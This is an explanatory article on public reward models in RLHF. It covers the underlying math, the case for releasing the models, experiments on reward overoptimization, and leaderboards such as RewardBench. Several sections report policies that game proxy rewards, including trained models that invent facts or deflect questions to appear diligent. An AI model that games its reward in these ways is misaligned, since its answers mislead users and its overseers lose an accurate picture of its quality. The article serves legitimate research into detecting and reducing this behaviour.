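# Public reward models as shared reference points in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback

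## What is a reward model, and why would researchers share one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Training requires more judgements than people can supply, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters) of a public reward model. Since 2023, researchers have used public reward models to train language models, build datasets and measure results without collecting human preferences themselves.

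### The RLHF pipeline

Most later work follows a recipe from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned the company's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers earned higher rewards. The model being adjusted is called the policy.

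Researchers split a ranking into preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. The reward model trained on these pairs is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. It can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 175 billion parameters because this saved compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

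A reward is a fairly noisy prediction of which answers one group of paid raters would prefer. People disagree about answers, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test of generalization, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts agreement between people and reward models in the early papers at roughly 60 to 75%.

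### Turning preferences into numbers

The link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose $A$ has a reward of 2.0 and $B$ a reward of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose $A$. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of 3.0 means about 95%.

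Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose $A$ and 1.31 if the contractor chose $B$. The loss is higher for pairs that the model orders wrongly, and training changes the weights mostly in response to those pairs.

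Both formulas use only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 12.0 and 11.0 but leaves the predicted preference at 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Preference data therefore cannot determine a reward model's zero point, which may differ for every prompt. OpenAI set it by convention, shifting the rewards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Another developer may choose a different convention or none. So if one reward model gives an answer 3 and a different reward model gives a second answer 7, those scores don't show which answer is better.

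### Using a reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This does not change the policy's weights, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for running RLHF experiments cheaply, drew 1,024 answers per prompt by default.

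Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in OpenAI's third step, samples answers from the policy, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In RLHF it maximizes the reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting point,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; the average of the log ratio over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

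The right $\beta$ depends on the reward model. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.02 with a reward model trained on human preferences and 0.002 with one trained on simulated preferences, and noted that suitable values depend partly on the scale of the rewards. So reward models can differ in the spread of their scores as well as in their zero point, and a $\beta$ tuned for one may work badly with another.

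Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so a DPO-trained model has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more probable.

The substitution follows from PPO's objective. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward yields the log ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and any such term drops out of the comparison between two answers. One practical consequence, as Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* points out, is that scoring answers with a DPO-trained model also requires the model from which it was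 fine-tuned. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, the first author of the 2023 history of RLHF.)

Overoptimization happens when the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as people would judge it, falls. The reward model only estimates human preference, and a policy optimized strongly enough against it comes to favor answers that the model scores too highly. Researchers can track this effect by using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

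### What a reward model costs, and why outsiders had few

Labels for a small reward model cost little, and the computing is quick. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $3,000 for the 10,000 pairs that their human-preference models used. Most of the training methods they compared took under two hours for 7-billion-parameter models on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors. They also prompted OpenAI's commercial models to imitate human raters, which cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons. Without the noise that the researchers added for training, these simulated raters agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human.

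OpenAI's own effort was much larger. Its 33,000 prompts, with four to nine ranked answers each, yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. At AlpacaFarm's price per comparison, 200,000 pairs would cost about $60,000, though this is a rough estimate because ranking several answers together is faster than judging them two at a time. OpenAI also had about 40 contractors it had screened and trained, and prompts from its customers, neither of which an outside group could easily buy.

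A university laboratory in 2023 could therefore afford a modest reward model, but it had no access to the ones behind the leading chatbots. Lambert and colleagues observed that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. They noted that outsiders could find a closed chatbot's weak points by attacking it through its public interface, but could not test a private reward model this way, even though its owner might reuse it to train the next system. In spring 2023 Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models. Lambert guessed that none did so because they expected no one to use the access or feared that rivals would use it to copy their models.

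DPO probably made public reward models even scarcer, because from May 2023 developers could train on preferences without building a separate reward model. Interconnects' *Evaluations* still described reward models as "almost nonexistent in the open" in March 2024, in the post that announced RewardBench, the first leaderboard for them. Lambert had been campaigning for access for a year by then, and the phrase slightly overstates the shortage. The same post reports an evaluation of more than 30 available models, although that count includes chat models trained with DPO.

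### The case for releasing them

An early argument for releasing reward models appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, in the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* claims that open reward models are essential for building safe AI and that companies could release theirs and still compete.

The first claim relies on the idea of an alignment tax, meaning any extra burden of making a system behave as intended. The post adopts an existing division of this tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. It argues that a free reward model reduces all three, because everyone gets a better training signal, nobody has to pay for a new one, and work can start sooner. It even puts the development cost at zero, which is true only if the released model fits the new user's task. The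 post also argues that if the reward model were public, many more people could look for ways it fails while the stakes are still low, and could see whose values it encodes.

The LessWrong post also responds to the worry that openness spreads dangerous technology. It argues that a language model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, the long first phase of learning from text, so a reward model adds little to what a malicious user could do. Researchers disagreed about open release at the time. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) describes opposition to it as common among alignment researchers, but defends open release on the condition that open models stay well behind those of the leading laboratories. The LessWrong post also predicts that a shared project would outdo any company's private reward model, because hard cases such as mathematical proofs need ratings from experts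 whom no single firm could assemble. It gives no evidence for this beyond the analogy with open-source software.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter who feared that people would overoptimize against a released reward model and that the backlash against the results might outweigh the benefits. The commenter would have preferred a release of the finished chat models. The thread also included a comparison with search-engine optimization, in which writers shape a page to suit a known ranking formula. Once the scoring model was public, people could similarly word dishonest text to score well. The author conceded that this was a fair point and suggested keeping two reward functions, an open one for training and a hidden one for testing. Overoptimization also affects private reward models, but releasing a model lets more people optimize against it, and for longer.

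### The models that came out, and three ways to use them

The public reward models that recur most in later research are these, in rough order of release.

| Year | Reward model | Maker | Parameters | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAssistant | OpenAssistant project, organized by LAION | 0.4 to 6.9 billion | DeBERTa v3; Pythia |
| 2023 | AlpacaFarm | Stanford University | 7 billion | LLaMA |
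| 2023 | PairRM | LLM-Blender project | 0.4 billion | DeBERTa v3 |
| 2023 | Starling-RM-7B | University of California, Berkeley | 7 billion | Llama 2 Chat |
| 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | Nexusflow | 34 billion | Yi |
| 2024 | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | sfairXC, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | 8 billion | Llama 3 |
| 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | RLHFlow | 8 billion | Llama 3 |
| 2024 | Skywork-Reward | Skywork | 8 and 27 billion | Llama 3.1; Gemma 2 |

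PairRM reads two answers together and outputs which is better, while the others score each answer alone. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested models ranging in size from PairRM to a DPO-trained chat model with 70 billion parameters.

Researchers use a reward model as a training signal when PPO adjusts a policy to raise its rewards. They also use it to label preference pairs for DPO, by sampling several answers to each prompt and marking the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They use it for evaluation too, when they report a finished policy's average reward or replace human judges with the reward model in an experiment.

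The missing zero point does not matter in any of these uses as long as one reward model does all the scoring. When the model labels preferences, only the order of the answers to each prompt matters. In PPO training, adding a function of the prompt to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues show. When the model is used to compare two policies on the same prompts, both average rewards contain the same unknown offset, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Two laboratories that each train their own reward model cannot compare average rewards in this way, so sharing one gives them a common scale as well as a saving.

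Researchers who share a reward model also share its errors. If the model overrates long answers, a policy trained on it will tend to write long answers, researchers who label a dataset with it will mark long answers as chosen, and those who evaluate with it will count the extra length as progress. Researchers who use the same reward model for both training and evaluation cannot detect overoptimization, because they are reporting the same score that training increased.

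## How did public reward models open overoptimization to outside study?

Human raters could show when overoptimization sets in, but tracing its course takes many ratings at many stages of optimization, and the differences between stages are often small. In 2022 OpenAI researchers replaced the raters with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate it, optimized answers against the proxies, and recorded how the gold model's scores changed. Every model in that experiment was private, so outsiders who wanted to repeat it needed another large reward model to serve as gold. In 2023 Stanford's AlpacaFarm release gave them one with 7 billion parameters.

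### OpenAI's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from the policy and labeled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer that the gold model scored higher as chosen. They held out 10,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model. Because rewards have no natural zero, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

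One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The proxy reward was far too high for that answer. Results vary erratically between prompts, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many of them.

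### The fitted curves

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on the number of answers drawn:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Drawing 1,000 answers per prompt gives a divergence of 5.9 nats. PPO has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from sampled answers.

Gao and colleagues defined a distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that these two formulas fit the average gold reward $R$:

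$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how much gold reward early optimization gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). The coefficients depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on.

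The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

(The distance at which the maximum occurs is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, which a figure caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score.) Suppose $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which is 4 nats, or about 150 answers per prompt. The gain would disappear at $d = 4$, which would take some 24 million answers. With a worse proxy whose $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ is 0.5, the peak is half as high and comes after about six answers. For RL, by the same calculation, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$.

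OpenAI's researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with at most 1,000 answers per prompt. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The RL formula had no comparable test, and it cannot hold very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

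Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend heavily on their settings.

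Why should the gold reward fall at all, and not merely level off? Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random error, both with normal distributions. Then selecting answers with a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, by a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

of the increase in proxy score. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of error wastes effort but never makes the answers worse. A fall requires something else. The errors might have heavy tails, so that most of the very highest proxy scores belong to answers the proxy has wildly overrated. Or the policy might leave the range of answers on which the proxy was reliable. Gao and colleagues thought the latter was mainly responsible. In their example, longer answers are always better in the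 proxy's training data, so the proxy goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

### The same experiment with public parts

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), at Cambridge and University College London, rebuilt this experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They also used Pythia models to make proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. AlpacaFarm supplied the instructions and the gold reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences.

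The researchers first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 example answers. The policy then generated two answers to each instruction, and the researchers used the gold model's scores to label one as chosen and the other as rejected. They made one dataset with these labels unchanged and another with 25% of them reversed, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained the proxies on answers to 46,000 prompts, and the proxies reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

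The new element was the ensemble. Each consisted of five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The hope was that an answer which fools one member will not fool the others. The researchers combined the five rewards in three ways:

| Method | Reward used for optimization |
|---|---|
| Mean optimization | The average of the five rewards |
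| Worst-case optimization | The lowest of the five rewards |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization | The average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the five rewards |

Suppose four members give an answer a reward of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest reward is 1, and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted reward is 0. Another answer gets 1.5 from all five. Mean optimization picks the first answer, while the other two methods pick the second.

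The best-of-n runs went up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The formula gives

$$\log 12{,}500 - \frac{12{,}499}{12{,}500} \approx 9.43 - 1.00 = 8.43 \text{ nats}$$

Generating and scoring these answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or three and a half days on a machine with eight of them. Each further nat requires almost three times as many answers. Matching OpenAI's 60,000 answers per prompt on the same number of prompts would have taken nearly 3,400 processor-hours and added only 1.6 nats.

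Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold reward of best-of-n sampling by about 30% over single proxies when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong (the paper's abstract says 70%). The gold reward did not fall under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimization, but mean optimization led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

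These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which are more informative. In the noisy case, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher on about 58% of prompts, a moderate advantage. The advantage was larger with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, where uncertainty weighting won 74% of the time.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization over the ensemble reduced it but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which produced a substantially worse policy.

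### What the rebuild confirmed

The gold reward again rose and then fell with a different family of language models and a gold model from another institution. Larger proxies and more training data again gave better results. Coste and colleagues took this as a sign that overoptimization is general, which seems right for the shape of the curves. They described their reproduction as qualitative and did not estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their own models, so it supports OpenAI's general finding but not its formulas.

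Overoptimization was also harder to see than in the original experiment. The group had trouble observing it in the best-of-n reproduction without label noise over the range it could test, so it used 25% noise, whereas OpenAI had used none. Some noise is realistic, since human raters disagree at least that often, but the severity of overoptimization in the reproduction then depended partly on the noise level the researchers chose. Randomly reversing labels is also a crude model of disagreement, because it affects obvious comparisons as often as close ones, while people probably disagree mostly about close ones.

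### Gold models in later papers

Other groups adopted the protocol quickly, but they mostly trained their own gold models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, wanted to avoid keeping several reward models in memory. Their method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from a single proxy. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding $e$, and its last layer converts that into a reward. The uncertainty is

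$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

where $M$ summarizes the embeddings of the training data and $b$ sets the overall scale. $U$ is small for answers that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. AdvPO then trains the policy against the most pessimistic last layer that is still plausible given this uncertainty.

To test it, the group trained 13-billion-parameter gold models for two datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts, and used 7-billion-parameter proxies. They sampled each label with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigned to it, which makes errors more common on close comparisons, and then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They also set PPO's KL penalty to zero to make overoptimization as severe as they could. On both datasets, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO.

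Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the protocol in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* to study the cause of the fall. They trained a gold model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings. They sorted the policy's answers by whether they contained any token (a word or part of a word) that was extremely improbable given the proxy's training data. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76% of comparisons between answers without such tokens, but on only 58 to 62% of those between answers with them. The share of answers with improbable tokens grew as PPO went on. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that the policy moves out of the proxy's reliable range. Their remedy gives any such token a very low value during training, and in their experiments the gold reward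 kept rising.

Work from 2026 has varied the gold standard further. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used two gold reward models and chose proxies of matched accuracy, so that accuracy alone could not explain differences between them. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward came without a corresponding gain in gold reward, which leveled off instead of collapsing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the method to generative reward models, which produce their verdict as text, and again measures the policies with a learned gold model. In its experiments, larger reward models led to better policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy.

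*Rubric Dropout* (2026) replaces learned rewards with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. The proxy was the rubric score on the training task, and the gold standard was a rubric score on a different benchmark. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The familiar overoptimization curve can therefore appear even when neither the proxy nor the gold standard is a Bradley-Terry reward model.

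| Year | Work | Gold standard | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | OpenAI's private 6B InstructGPT reward model | GPT-3 reward models, 3M to 3B |
| 2023 | Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm's public 7B reward model | Pythia reward models, 7M to 1.3B |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Their own 13B reward models, one per dataset | LLaMA reward models, 7B |
| 2025 | Dai and colleagues | Their own 8B reward model, based on Llama 3 | Three reward models, 774M to 2.7B |
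| 2026 | Wang and colleagues | Two gold reward models | Reward models of matched accuracy |
| 2026 | *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | A learned gold model | Generative reward models |
| 2026 | *Rubric Dropout* | Rubric score on another benchmark | Rubric score on the training task |

In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe both of their gold models as LLaMA-13B in the main text, but in the appendix they list Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, as the one for the dialogue dataset.

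The first four papers used four different gold standards, so readers can't compare the heights of their curves across papers. The best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues have the same horizontal axis, because the KL formula depends only on $n$, but readers can compare only their shapes. PPO curves are harder to compare because the estimated divergence also depends on the estimator. Readers can directly compare curves within a single paper, where every method used the same gold model, prompts and starting policy.

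This has made disagreements hard to settle. Coste and colleagues reported that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization in PPO. Dai and colleagues implemented the same two conservative methods with four reward models each, and found that both still overoptimized. But their experiment also used a different gold model, proxies, policy and data, any of which might explain the difference. They ran a further test on AlpacaFarm's data, but with a new gold model of their own instead of the public one, which would at least have kept the scale the same.

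### Can a learned model stand in for the truth?

The main objection to all of these experiments is that the gold model is also a learned reward model with defects. AlpacaFarm's gold model was trained on about 10,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, fewer than the number it later labeled to train the proxies. In OpenAI's riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers concerned a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge". Gold rewards are also not a check on facts. Coste and colleagues print sample answers from policies that use their conservative ensembles as examples of good quality. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, four of these policies name the right one but give its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles.

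The experiments show that a proxy trained on a finite set of labels becomes a worse guide to the source of those labels as optimization continues. The gold model's defects don't weaken this finding, because its scores define what counts as good. The defects matter when someone uses the curves to decide how far to optimize a chatbot for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out any gap between labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over. If the gold and proxy models both score the same answers too highly, the gold reward can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline, and the experiment will understate the problem.

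Dai and colleagues tried to address this by replacing the gold model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose chat model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and optimized policies against it with PPO, a worst-case ensemble and their own method. GPT-4o then compared answers from the starting policy and from two checkpoints of each run. The group converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and the starting policy scored 1,178.

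| Method | Elo after 79 steps | Elo after 158 steps | Wins against the starting policy after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1,202 | 1,195 | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported method | 1,225 | 1,254 | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout all three runs, so PPO shows the expected pattern of a slight improvement followed by a decline to below the starting point. The order of the methods also agrees with the gold-model experiments. But the evidence for the decline is weak. The paper calls it severe, yet PPO's earlier checkpoint beat its later one only 52.6% of the time. The published win rates have no confidence intervals, and in a sample of 500 comparisons two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in four. Two checkpoints are also too few to locate a peak.

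The test also involves no human judgement, although the paper calls GPT-4o's verdicts human evaluation. The reward model had learned from the ratings of GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, so GPT-4o is not an independent judge of the result. GPT-4o may well catch errors that a small reward model misses, but it probably shares some of the preferences that produced the training labels. Chat models also have their own biases as judges. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers.

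They dealt with this by having GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders and giving the pair to three people whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. For this evaluation they trained the reward model on the datasets' original human preferences, without a gold model. AdvPO beat PPO on 75% of 100 Reddit summaries and lost on 18%. On 200 dialogues it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. This is the better evidence that a method that looks good under a gold model can also produce answers people prefer, but it compares finished policies, so it cannot show when overoptimization began.

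Researchers can test for some failures without an overall judge of quality. An invented fact about a nonexistent thing, for example, is wrong whatever reward the gold model gives it. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about things that do not exist. One of their proxies rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts in 97 to 100% of these probes. Another rewarded appearing diligent, and policies trained on it deflected 67 to 98% of factual questions.

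## What do reward-model leaderboards measure?

Reward-model leaderboards measure how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher reward. Their organizers collect prompts with answers whose relative quality they already know, then run each reward model on them. This takes minutes, while optimizing a policy against a reward model and checking the result with a gold model can take hundreds of processor-hours. A leaderboard score depends only on the order of the rewards, so reward models with different zero points and scales can appear in one ranking, but the score ignores how far apart the rewards are.

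### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 with 2,985 prompts in four sections. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, so a reward model that guesses at random scores 50%.

| Section | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chatbot, or highly rated | From a weak chatbot, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Slightly worse, or subtly off the instruction |
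| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a reference solution in mathematics | Code with a bug, or a model's incorrect solution |

A fifth part, Prior Sets, contains about 17,200 comparisons from older preference datasets, which developers had used to test their reward models. Disagreement among raters caps accuracy on some of these datasets at 60 to 70%. This was one reason for building new pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason.

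Most section scores are simply the percentage of prompts that the reward model gets right. In Reasoning, the 447 mathematics prompts together count as much as the 984 coding prompts. The total is an average of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. ArmoRM, the leader in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets:

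$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3}{4} = 90.8$$

Many later papers leave out the older sets, so the same reward model can have different published totals. FsfairX scores 83.6 in the RewardBench paper and 84.7, the average of the other four sections, in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Skywork-Reward-V2* also lists ArmoRM at 90.4, which doesn't match its total with or without the older sets.

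Whether the scoring formula includes the older sets can also change the ranking. With them, RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model, scores higher than the DPO-trained chat model StableLM 2 12B, 79.3 to 77.4. Without them, StableLM leads 81.0 to 79.8. DPO-trained models generally do badly on the older sets, so including them favors models trained specifically to predict preferences.

### What the pairs can and cannot show

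In the Chat section, Lambert and colleagues mostly paired answers from a strong chatbot with answers from a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small early model from Stanford. FsfairX gets 99.4% of these pairs right. A reward model that can roughly distinguish strong chatbots from weak ones by their answers will do well here, even if it cannot rank two good answers.

Chat Hard is more informative. Most of its pairs come from LLMBar, a dataset that includes answers designed to fool language models acting as judges. In 134 of the pairs, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Starling-RM-34B is right on 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31% of these 134, compared with 68% for ArmoRM. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so Starling-RM-34B must consistently overrate something about the wrong answers.

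The Safety total can make it hard to tell whether a reward model favors refusals too much or too little. A refusal is correct for 490 of the prompts, and a helpful answer is correct for the other 250, which contain alarming words but are harmless. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66%, and one that always preferred compliance would score 34%. Real models come close to both extremes. UltraRM-13B, trained mainly for helpfulness, is right on 95% of the harmless prompts but on only 18% of one set of dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is right on 93% of the same dangerous requests but on only 42% of the harmless prompts.

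In the coding pairs, the correct and incorrect programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so style is little help in telling them apart. The mathematics pairs lack this safeguard. The paper introducing RewardMATH, a later mathematics benchmark, objects that RewardBench compares human-written solutions with solutions written by language models, so a reward model could pick the right one by recognizing human writing, without following the argument. RewardBench's own summary of its data describes these pairs as human answers against faulty machine answers. The mathematics pairs make up half of the Reasoning score and so an eighth of the four-section total.

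Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, objected more broadly to benchmarks of this kind. When researchers produce a rejected answer by altering a good one or changing the prompt, they choose the kind of error it contains, which may be quite different from the errors a policy makes during training.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. Except in the Ties section, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

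| Section | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | They reach an incorrect result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are equally correct |

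The checking method varies by section. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues kept an item only when GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the right answer, which removed about 30% of the candidates. A program checks the rules in the instruction-following section, and the researchers verified every math item by hand.

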